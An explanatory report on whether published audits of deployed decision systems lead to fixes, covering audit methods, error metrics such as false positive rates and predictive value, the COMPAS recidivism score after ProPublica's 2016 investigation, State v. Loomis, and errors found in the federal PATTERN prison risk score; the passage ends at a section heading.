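# Do published findings of flaws in deployed AI systems lead to fixes?

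## What counts as a flaw finding and what counts as a fix

Courts, police forces, hospitals and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them make decisions about people. A judge may consult a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Police officers may search a database of faces to match a photograph. Hospital software may analyze a scan, or warn a nurse that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers and journalists have repeatedly published evidence that such systems make serious errors. It is harder to establish whether the errors then went away.

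A *finding* is a published, evidence-based claim by outsiders that a system in use makes a particular kind of error. Requiring that the system be in use excludes a good deal of research. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of the literature on testing algorithms, left out 13 papers because the systems in them did not face the public; one of these papers simulated hypothetical recommendation algorithms. A finding need not show that anyone has been harmed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common way of reporting faults in AI systems, uses "incident" only for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Its wider term, "flaw", also covers faults that have not yet hurt anyone.

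Most findings come from an *audit*, a test of a system's outputs by people who did not build it, with or without the vendor's help. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call auditors external if they have no contract with the organisation they are testing. External auditors can choose their own targets, but they struggle to get information, and companies may retaliate or attack their methods after they publish.

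### The parties

*Understanding CVD*, a guide from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the repair of security holes in software, distinguishes the vendor from the deployer. The *vendor* builds and supplies the system, and the *deployer* is the hospital, court, police force or company that uses it. A cloud company that runs its own software for its customers is both, and it can correct the product for all of them at once, unlike a vendor whose software runs on a hospital's own computers.

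The guide's other roles are the finder of the flaw, the reporter and the coordinator. It has no role for the people a system is used on, which is a real gap for AI. A firm with a faulty accounting program has its own reasons to install the fix. When a risk score is faulty, the court decides whether to install the fix, but the error affects the defendant. Defendants and patients seldom chose the system and may not know it exists.

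The fourth party is the regulator, a public body with legal power over vendors or deployers. It may be able to demand a correction, restrict sales or impose a fine, but only where a law covers the product.

### How outsiders test a system

The simplest way to test a deployed system is to use it as a customer would. Many vendors sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. The tester collects inputs with known right answers, such as photographs of people whose identities are certain, submits them and counts the mistakes, often separately for men and women or for different ethnic groups. Other researchers can repeat the test with the same inputs. However, the test covers only the version and settings available that day, and a police force may be using an older version.

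Vendors rarely let outsiders read a system's code, and even a reading of the code can leave it unclear how the deployed system behaves. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the code that the social network X had published. The release left out the ranking models and the live settings, so the auditors could not tell which parts of the code were running or how they affected users.

A second way to find flaws is to use public records. Government agencies keep records of the scores they assign to people, and in many places journalists and campaigners can demand copies and compare each score with what the person went on to do. Unlike an API test, this method examines decisions made about real people. But the records usually contain only a proxy for the outcome that matters, such as a new arrest rather than a new crime, and the method works badly for private companies, which don't have to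 release their files.

Hospitals can use a third method. A hospital that has installed a prediction product has both the product's scores and its patients' later diagnoses, so its researchers can compare the two. Statisticians call this *external validation*, which means testing a prediction model on people or sites that its builders did not use to develop it. The word "validated" alone means much less. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, people use the word inconsistently, and many models that have undergone some form of validation still perform poorly.

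When researchers cannot access a product at all, they sometimes build a similar model from similar data and look for the error there. This can reveal why a method fails, but it cannot show that a particular product fails, and no vendor has to respond. Birhane and colleagues excluded hypothetical models that researchers had trained themselves from their collection of audits. They did accept a widely used open-source model as a stand-in for a commercial product, in one instance because the product was built on it.

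### Measuring the error

Suppose that a hospital runs a warning system on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the condition it looks for. The system gives every patient a score and raises an alert above a certain *threshold*. The results, all invented, are these:

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

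*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The 4 it misses give a *false negative rate* of 20%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the system leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The 49 it wrongly flags give a *false positive rate* of 5%.

These are respectable figures, and yet a nurse who answers the alerts will find that about three in four are false. Only 16 of the 65 flagged patients have the condition, so the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who do have it, is about 25%. The reason is plain from the bottom row. A small percentage of a very large group (5% of 980) outnumbers a large percentage of a very small one (80% of 20). Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula, in which prevalence means the share of people who have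 the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The share of a test's positive results that are correct, called its positive predictive value, can depend mostly on how common the condition is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the positive predictive value is 2.0%. If 1,000 in 10,000 are, it is 81.6%. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and on every problem at least 65% of the participants answered incorrectly. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students. A vendor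 can therefore quote an accurate specificity and still leave a buyer with the wrong idea of how many alerts will be false.

Changing a system's decision threshold to reduce false alarms makes it miss more real cases, and vice versa. Monaghan and colleagues describe a measure used to decide which men should have a prostate biopsy. Raising its threshold from 0.08 to 0.15 increased specificity from 16% to 57% but reduced sensitivity from 98% to 72%. So a vendor who responds to complaints about false alarms by raising the threshold may not have improved the model at all. A follow-up that counts only false alarms will record a success even though the system now misses more sick people.

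*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It often drops when a model is used on new patients. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, reports that AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients, and that only a third of the studies had checked. A high AUROC also doesn't prove that a system helps anyone. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that no AUROC value marks a model as useful, and point out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every estimated risk were divided by 100, the AUROC would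 stay the same, but doctors would no longer treat even the patients in greatest danger.

### From a reply to a better outcome

A *fix* is a change that reduces the reported error in the system as people use it. An announcement is not yet a fix, and neither is a new version that nobody has installed. Five questions separate the stages:

1. Did the vendor reply?
2. Did the product change?
3. Did deployers install the change?
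4. Did an independent *re-audit*, a later repeat of the audit, confirm the change?
5. Did outcomes for people improve?

CERT/CC makes a similar division for security holes, in which the vendor prepares a patch, the reporter confirms that it works and the deployer installs it. Ending at installation is reasonable for a security hole, since the whole aim is to close it, but a hospital buys a warning system to reduce patient deaths.

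Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A vendor may reply only to dispute the method, or it may accept the report but lack the information to act on it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Once a corrected version exists, each deployer still has to obtain it, test it and perhaps retrain its staff, and the old version keeps producing scores in the meantime.

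Installed changes can go unconfirmed because nobody repeats the test, which is hard to do. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits and found that they had left out details that could affect the result, such as how long a simulated user should watch each video. Even an exact repeat has a weakness, because the vendor already knows what the test contains. *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on the ethics of auditing face recognition, found that companies had their smallest gaps between groups on the task that auditors had publicly tested, and suggested that audits may push companies to improve on that task alone. The most convincing re-audit would use the old test for comparison and a new one that the vendor has not seen.

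Even a confirmed improvement may leave people no better off. Staff who have learned to ignore an alarm that goes off too often may keep ignoring it after it starts going off less. An accurate warning helps little if it comes after the doctor has begun treatment, and a judge may give a corrected score no weight.

The sequence can also start in the middle. A hospital that raises its own alert threshold changes how the system works for its nurses, even though the vendor has said nothing and has not changed the product.

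*Withdrawal*, a decision to stop selling or using a system instead of repairing it, should be treated separately from a fix. The EU AI Act also distinguishes the two. From December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, Article 20 will require a provider (the Act's word for a vendor) whose system breaks the rules to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Under Article 3, withdrawal keeps a system from reaching the market, while a recall takes back or switches off copies that deployers already have. This difference matters because a vendor can stop selling a product that its existing customers keep using for years. If those customers do stop, a rival's system or unaided human judgement takes its place, with errors that the audit never measured.

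New rules are also a separate outcome from fixes. A legislature may respond to a finding by passing a law that covers a whole class of products from a future date, but the product that prompted the law may stay unchanged. Vendors also fix single products without any new rule, which leaves their competitors free to sell products with the same flaw.

### Did the finding cause the change?

Even if all five answers are yes, the finding may have played no part in the fix. Birhane and colleagues count a change as an audit's impact only if it is a "direct consequence" of the audit, and they concede that such consequences are hard to detect and measure.

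Vendors often change their products for reasons unrelated to audits. *A Code-Level Audit of X* cites a 2023 statement by the company's chief executive that its algorithm was updated every 24 to 48 hours. At roughly that pace, a vendor would make well over a hundred updates between two audits a year apart, and the auditors cannot know which of them, if any, were made in response to their work. An improvement could also come from a lawsuit, a large customer's complaint or a better model already in development.

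A product's measured error can also change when the product does not. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, in Great Britain and Ireland, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients and surgery had changed, and the model's error grew. Such changes can also make a product look better. If 40 of the 1,000 invented patients had the condition instead of 20, the same system at the same threshold would raise 32 true alerts and 48 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise from 25% to 40%.

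Some evidence strengthens the claim that a finding caused a fix. A vendor's statement that it acted on the finding helps, although a company may want to appear responsive, or may prefer to deny that critics influenced it. An improvement confined to the reported error is stronger evidence than a general one. A comparison with vendors that the finding did not name is better still. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the companies from an earlier audit and added two that it had not covered. Without earlier figures for the added companies, the comparison shows how they performed at the second test but not how much they had changed. They could also have read about the first audit in the press, and if they improved their products because of it, the comparison will understate the audit's effect.

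## The COMPAS recidivism score after the 2016 ProPublica investigation

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Courts and prison services in the United States use its scores to help decide whom to release, whom to supervise closely and who needs treatment. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published evidence that the program made different kinds of mistakes for Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, denied that the score was biased. Much research followed, but the program seems to have continued much as before.

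### The product and its users

Tim Brennan, a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the main article of the investigation, reports that they sold the company in 2011 to Constellation Software, a Toronto-based conglomerate. In January 2017, according to the encyclopedia entry *COMPAS (software)*, Northpointe merged with other suppliers of court technology and became equivant. A year later the company was still signing statements as Northpointe, "doing business as" equivant, and defending the same score.

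To produce a score, an official works through 137 questions, taking some answers from the defendant and some from criminal records. The questions cover whether a parent ever went to prison, how many friends take illegal drugs and how often the defendant got into fights at school, but not race. The program uses different subsets of the answers for different scales, including one for any new crime and one for violent crime.

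In the last step, the program converts each raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference population, the norm group (Severson, 2026, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*). Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 7 means that the defendant's raw score falls in the seventh tenth of the norm group, though it is easy to misread as a 70% chance of reoffending. With a different norm group, the same answers might produce a 6 or an 8.

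Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008. Its jails were crowded, and the sheriff's office wanted to identify people whom judges could safely release before trial. New York State tested the program on probationers in 2001 and had extended it to every probation department outside New York City by 2010. Wisconsin began using it statewide in 2012, at each step from sentencing to parole.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge, James Babler, saw the COMPAS scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. Babler overturned Zilly's plea deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. Brennan testified on appeal that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, and Babler cut the term to 18 months. Babler said he would probably have given the same sentence without the score.

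### What ProPublica measured

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the reporters' method. They chose Broward County because it was large, used COMPAS before trial and was in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and searched for each of them in court and jail records up to April 1, 2016, matching by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found an error rate of 3.75%.

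ProPublica counted a defendant as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Northpointe's own guide gave two years as the period the score was meant to cover. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. The reporters treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to the guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do.

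For 7,214 people the reporters believed that they had a full two years of records. The results for the two largest groups were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
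| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk, meaning a medium or high score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been labelled low risk. When the reporters counted only high scores as higher risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times that for white defendants. They also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other recorded ways. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and later reoffending, they found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

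Researchers had tested COMPAS before ProPublica did. A group at Florida State University concluded in 2010 that it predicted about equally well for different races in Broward. A 2012 study of more than 16,000 people on probation in New York found that it was 71% accurate but did not examine race. Northpointe's own 2009 study found accuracy of 67% for Black men and 69% for white men. None of these studies counted false alarms by race, and a score can rank people equally well within each group while still producing most of its false alarms in one of them.

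ProPublica also found that COMPAS was not very accurate for anybody, a result that attracted less argument but may matter as much to defendants. Using concordance, a measure related to AUROC that accounts for time, it found that the ten-point score ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 66% of the time. Northpointe had reported 68% in its own study, which described 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. Only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime did so within two years. The low figure is unsurprising because violent reoffending is uncommon, but a judge who reads "high risk of violence" is unlikely to assume that the chance is one in five.

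### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe had objected in a letter before the article appeared. It then analyzed ProPublica's data, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says that the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its main argument concerned the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with higher-risk labels who reoffended. That share was about six in ten for both Black and white defendants, so a judge had no reason to read the label differently according to the defendant's race.

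ProPublica did not dispute this, and had published the same figures itself. Both sides counted the same people wrongly labeled higher-risk, but divided them by different totals. Northpointe measured how many of the people labeled higher-risk reoffended, while ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been labeled higher-risk. A judge has good reason to care about Northpointe's figure, since the judge knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend would care about ProPublica's.

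Northpointe also found some technical faults. ProPublica conceded in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that some time periods in one of its analyses wrongly overlapped. The mistake affected four of 10,985 people, and leaving them out did not change the result.

### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are mathematically linked. For a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* reoffend, FPR, FNR and PPV stand for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value.

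1. The score correctly flags *N* × p × (1 − FNR) people, which is the number of reoffenders less those it misses.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying this by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is *N* × (1 − p). The *N* cancels.

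The result is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With the Broward figures, the formula gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants. These match ProPublica's rates because the formula only rearranges the counts in the table. The formula is useful for working out what would happen if the score were "fair" in Northpointe's sense.

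If white defendants had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants but still reoffended at their own rate, their false positive rate would be 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. This remaining gap comes entirely from the first term, p/(1 − p), the ratio of people who reoffend to people who do not.

Equalizing the error rates instead would create a different disparity, in how often defendants labeled higher-risk reoffend. ProPublica found a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37% across all defendants. If both groups had those rates, 67% of Black defendants labeled higher-risk would reoffend, compared with 56% of white defendants with the same label. Northpointe could then fairly object that the label overstated the danger from white defendants relative to Black ones.

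Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores with many levels. If a score means the same risk in each group, its average cannot be equal across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who don't, unless its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The same limit applies to other risk scores, including the federal PATTERN score.

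The difference in reoffending rates explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. By itself, it would make the rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants, but the actual ratio was 1.9. The rest comes from the other two terms, mainly because the score missed a much larger share of white reoffenders. More accurate prediction would also shrink the gap, because a higher PPV makes the middle term smaller for both groups. The theorems rule out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but a considerably better score is still possible.

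The formula also relies on *p*, the measured reoffending rate, being accurate. ProPublica counted arrests, which depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop as well as on what people do. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the 51% measured for Black defendants is too high relative to the 39% for white defendants. A score can then predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating how many Black defendants commit crimes. Researchers cannot determine the size of this effect from the Broward records.

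A fix was difficult because Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what the error was. Northpointe could have lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants by setting a higher threshold for them, but it would have had to use race openly and give up the property it was defending.

### Later criticisms

Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel reanalyzed ProPublica's data and sided with Northpointe. The Crime and Justice Institute, Bechtel's employer, reports that they found no evidence of predictive bias by race and considered ProPublica's conclusions unsupported. They tested calibration, meaning whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of race. Their result is good evidence that COMPAS is unbiased in that sense. But it does not change the false positives ProPublica counted, and a well calibrated score would be expected to produce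 a racial gap in false positive rates because the groups' reoffending rates differ.

The economist Matias Barenstein found a mistake in ProPublica's data. The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so anyone the sheriff's office scored after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. The sample therefore contained too many reoffenders, which inflated the reoffending rates and the positive predictive values. The main finding still holds. Surplus reoffenders cannot affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and they would shift the false negative rate only if their scores were unusual. Many researchers have used the file since 2016, and any reoffending rates they took from it contain the error. The values of *p* and PPV in the worked example above are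 also too high, but the argument does not depend on the exact numbers.

In January 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reopened the question of COMPAS's accuracy with a study in *Science Advances*. They asked people recruited online, with no training in criminal justice, to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants, and found that their predictions were about as accurate as COMPAS's. So were those of a simple model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample on which to validate their results. It also said they were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs, because most of the 137 questions measure a person's needs and don't affect the risk score.

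The company seems to be right about the inputs. Severson lists only five for the violence scale: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age and age at first arrest. This correction makes the comparison less surprising but no more favourable to COMPAS. If the risk score depends on a few facts, mostly about age and criminal history, a model with two such facts should predict almost as well. A 2014 study had already found that a model with four (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

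Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued that secrecy was a more serious problem than the bias ProPublica had reported. Northpointe's guide implied that the score changed linearly with age, but Rudin and colleagues found a nonlinear relationship in the Florida data. Anyone who relied on the guide could make mistakes, and they thought ProPublica had done so. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe, and Rudin and colleagues took the reply as a sign that the company may indeed have transformed age nonlinearly.

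Rudin and colleagues also worried about officials' data-entry mistakes, which are hard to notice when nobody outside the company can recompute a score. Angwin and colleagues had reported a possible case: James Rivelli, arrested for shoplifting, received a low score of 3 despite a record that included aggravated assault and drug trafficking. He told a reporter that he had spent five years in a Massachusetts prison, and guessed that Broward did not count it. Records from other states are supposed to count. An official may have left his out, or the formula may have given it little weight, but an outsider can't tell which without knowing the weights.

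### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was already considering COMPAS when ProPublica published. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, after prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process for three reasons: Northpointe's secrecy kept him from checking their accuracy, they described groups rather than him, and they took account of his sex. He did not argue that the scores were racially biased.

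The Wisconsin Supreme Court heard *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) on April 5, about seven weeks before the ProPublica article, and ruled on July 13, about seven weeks after it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could see and dispute his answers to the COMPAS questions, even if he could not see how the program weighed them. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS.

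But the court restricted what judges may do with the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat them as the deciding factor on whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and carry five warnings:

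- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS puts a disproportionate number of minority offenders in the higher risk categories.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Users must keep checking such tools and updating their norm groups.
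- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

ProPublica's investigation influenced parts of two of the five warnings. The majority opinion describes the Broward analysis, notes that Northpointe disputed it, and cites *Machine Bias* on the lack of a Wisconsin validation study. On race, the court also cited an older study. In a footnote, the justices declined to endorse any of the research for or against COMPAS. The bans on using scores to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long, did not come from ProPublica. The state's corrections department had already printed that instruction in Loomis's pre-sentence report.

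The warning about the national sample was partly out of date before the court issued it. In a notice to staff, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), the Wisconsin Department of Corrections announced that from January 25, 2016 it would compare adults with norm groups drawn from Wisconsin, the largest built from 76,776 assessments. It expected scores to shift slightly. The rest of the warning still held, because changing the norm group is not validation, which would require checking whether people with high scores reoffended more. Anyone who compared Wisconsin scores from 2015 and 2017 might find a difference and wrongly credit ProPublica's article, which appeared four months after the change.

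The court had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining it, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake. She would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. The warnings require less. They state that researchers have raised questions about race, but not how large the disparity is or what a judge should do about a Black defendant with a score of 6.

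Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), a reprint of ProPublica's report, led with the court's concerns and the new warnings. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by the vendor, Equivant, emphasized the court's approval instead, with the subtitle "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". Both descriptions are accurate. The state had stopped including scores in pre-sentence reports while it waited for the decision, which allowed it to resume.

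### Research and use since 2016

ProPublica published its data along with the article, which probably did as much for the article's influence as the finding itself. Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and Barenstein could all work from the same file, as could anyone who doubted them. The dispute also gave researchers a concrete example of how definitions of fairness can conflict. H2O's online casebook *Ethics & Governance of Artificial Intelligence (EGAI)* includes Northpointe's reply as assigned reading. But work on the Broward file concerns scores from 2013 and 2014, so it cannot serve as a re-audit showing whether COMPAS treats defendants differently now.

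Northpointe replied to ProPublica within weeks, but there seems to be no public record of it revising the score in response. The company rejected the finding, so it had little reason to make changes. It has published the variables that enter each risk scale, but according to Severson, the weights remained proprietary in 2026.

Officials who used COMPAS reacted calmly. In Broward County, an official at the sheriff's office told the reporters that the county would look at their findings "up close". The judge who oversaw most of the county's release hearings said that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years, so even a corrected score might have made little difference in his courtroom. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections referred to recent news reports in *Evidence-Based Practices and COMPAS*, an undated document among records released in 2016. The department told its staff that COMPAS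 should not be the sole or deciding factor in a sentence, and that it did not expect to change how it used the tool.

Nine years after the ProPublica investigation, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections was still paying for COMPAS. Its *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) records 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025 and spending of $1,156,321 on COMPAS and the software suite that contains it. Staff used the results to set levels of supervision and place people in treatment, and used the suite when preparing pre-sentence investigations.

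The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, also kept COMPAS, but staff use it to classify people within 72 hours of admission, which helps determine where they are housed. Northpointe carried out the jail's previous validation study in 2020. A newer study by Severson, a draft dated January 2026, covers 40,170 bookings between 2021 and 2024 and tests whether the scores predict misconduct in custody. It was designed to compare results by age and sex, but not by race.

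## The federal PATTERN score and pretrial risk scores

Northpointe, a private company, could reject ProPublica's finding about COMPAS and leave the score unchanged. The US Department of Justice has less freedom with PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), the score that federal prisons have used since 2020 under the First Step Act of 2018. The Act requires the attorney general to review the score every year and publish the results. The reviews exposed serious mistakes, which the department corrected, some of them slowly. Racial differences in the score's predictions remain, and the difference for Black men has grown.

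### What PATTERN predicts and what depends on it

PATTERN predicts two outcomes, each with separate scales for men and women. One is any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drunk driving. The other is an arrest for violence. Each scale adds points for factors such as youth, past crimes and misconduct in prison, and subtracts points for completed courses. The total on each scale puts the prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the higher of the two risk levels applies.

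Unlike the COMPAS weights, these points are public. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) prints them in full, so anyone can work out a score. On the general scale, a 25-year-old man with five criminal history points and no record of violence, escapes or misconduct gets 35 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history. He loses 2 for a high school diploma and 6 for having no drug problem, which leaves him with 43, or medium risk. Completing two courses would take off another 6 points and bring him to 37, which is low risk. Turning 26 would take off 7 points even if he completed no courses.

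The line between low and medium risk matters most. According to the same review, a prisoner with an eligible conviction can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved courses and activities, and one who stays at minimum or low risk earns 5 more. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) had described a harsher rule, under which medium- and high-risk prisoners earned no credits. In *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release*, Johnson (2022) quotes Jim Felman, a Florida lawyer, as saying that PATTERN in effect divides prisoners into those who can get out early and those who can't.

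The Act also requires the department, in each review, to validate the score statistically and check that it relies on things prisoners can change. The department must also compare reoffending rates among prisoners in the same category, looking for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups, and reduce any it finds "to the greatest extent possible". The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hires outside consultants to do the analysis. The consultants did not build PATTERN, but the department that owns it pays them.

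### The first release and the changes of January 2020

The Department of Justice released PATTERN in July 2019, after a government shutdown had taken up part of the 210 days allowed. Three consultants had built it from the records of about 223,000 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.80, depending on the scale, which is better than most such tools achieve in American prisons. The department's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) called the system "a good initial step".

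The department then invited criticism from advocates, researchers and the public. In response it removed two items, age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, that critics thought worsened racial disparities. It also gave prisoners more ways to lower their scores by counting more kinds of courses and adding items for the time since their last misconduct. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) describes the changes as a direct result of outside suggestions. Accuracy barely fell, with AUROC between 0.77 and 0.79.

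This response was quick and took fairly little work, partly because prisons had not yet begun to score anyone. They started in late January 2020 with the revised formula, version 1.2, so they did not have to reclassify prisoners or retrain staff who were used to an old form.

The department also thought that version 1.2 treated racial groups evenly, based on AUROC values between 0.75 and 0.80 for each group. But AUROC does not measure whether a score overstates one group's risk. The reviewers later ran a test that does, and they found racial differences in both version 1.2 and its successor.

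### The errors published in January 2021

In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired two criminologists, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the first annual review. They started with the data and computer code behind the score and found so many errors that they postponed the validation. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes two kinds of error.

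The simpler errors were misprints carried over from the department's reports into the prisons' scoring sheets. On the scale for violence by women, for example, the sheet gave twice the intended points for criminal history. Two other items had the wrong points, and a cutoff between minimum and low risk for men was wrong.

The other kind of error was in the statistical model. The developers meant to count completed courses but counted participation instead. They treated each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work programme. They also used people's ages at release, although prisons score people at the time of assessment. An error in one item can distort the weights of the others, and when Hester and Labrecque corrected the data, 37 of 60 weights changed.

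They compared version 1.2 with a provisional corrected version, using everyone in federal custody on November 28, 2020. The risk category changed for 14,170 of 130,669 people. Many of these changes, such as from minimum to low, did not affect credits, but 5,478 people crossed the line between low and medium. Judged by the corrected version, version 1.2 had rated 2,893 of them too high and 2,585 too low.

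The first text of the review, released on January 20, 2021, included a promise that the Bureau of Prisons would reassess all 14,170 people. A later text cut the number to 1,745, the people whose category changed because of the misprints alone. According to a footnote, this was because the attorney general had not approved the provisional version. The bureau did reassess the 1,745. Everyone else kept a score based on weights the department knew were faulty, and a year later Johnson reported that about 14,000 people were still in the wrong category.

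The department said the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had stopped prisoners from taking courses. That is a reasonable argument about credits, but the bureau had also used PATTERN as one factor in choosing whom to send to home confinement during the pandemic, and a wrong category could have affected those decisions.

Filling in the forms by hand caused a larger problem. Bureau researchers recalculated the scores of people in custody by computer and found that more than 20% had a different risk level from the one staff had recorded. The flawed formula had changed the category of about 11%. Staff made most of their mistakes on complicated items such as misconduct reports and courses. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, according to the National Institute of Justice. Nobody outside the prison system could have found these mistakes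 by studying the formula.

### Version 1.3 and the new cut points

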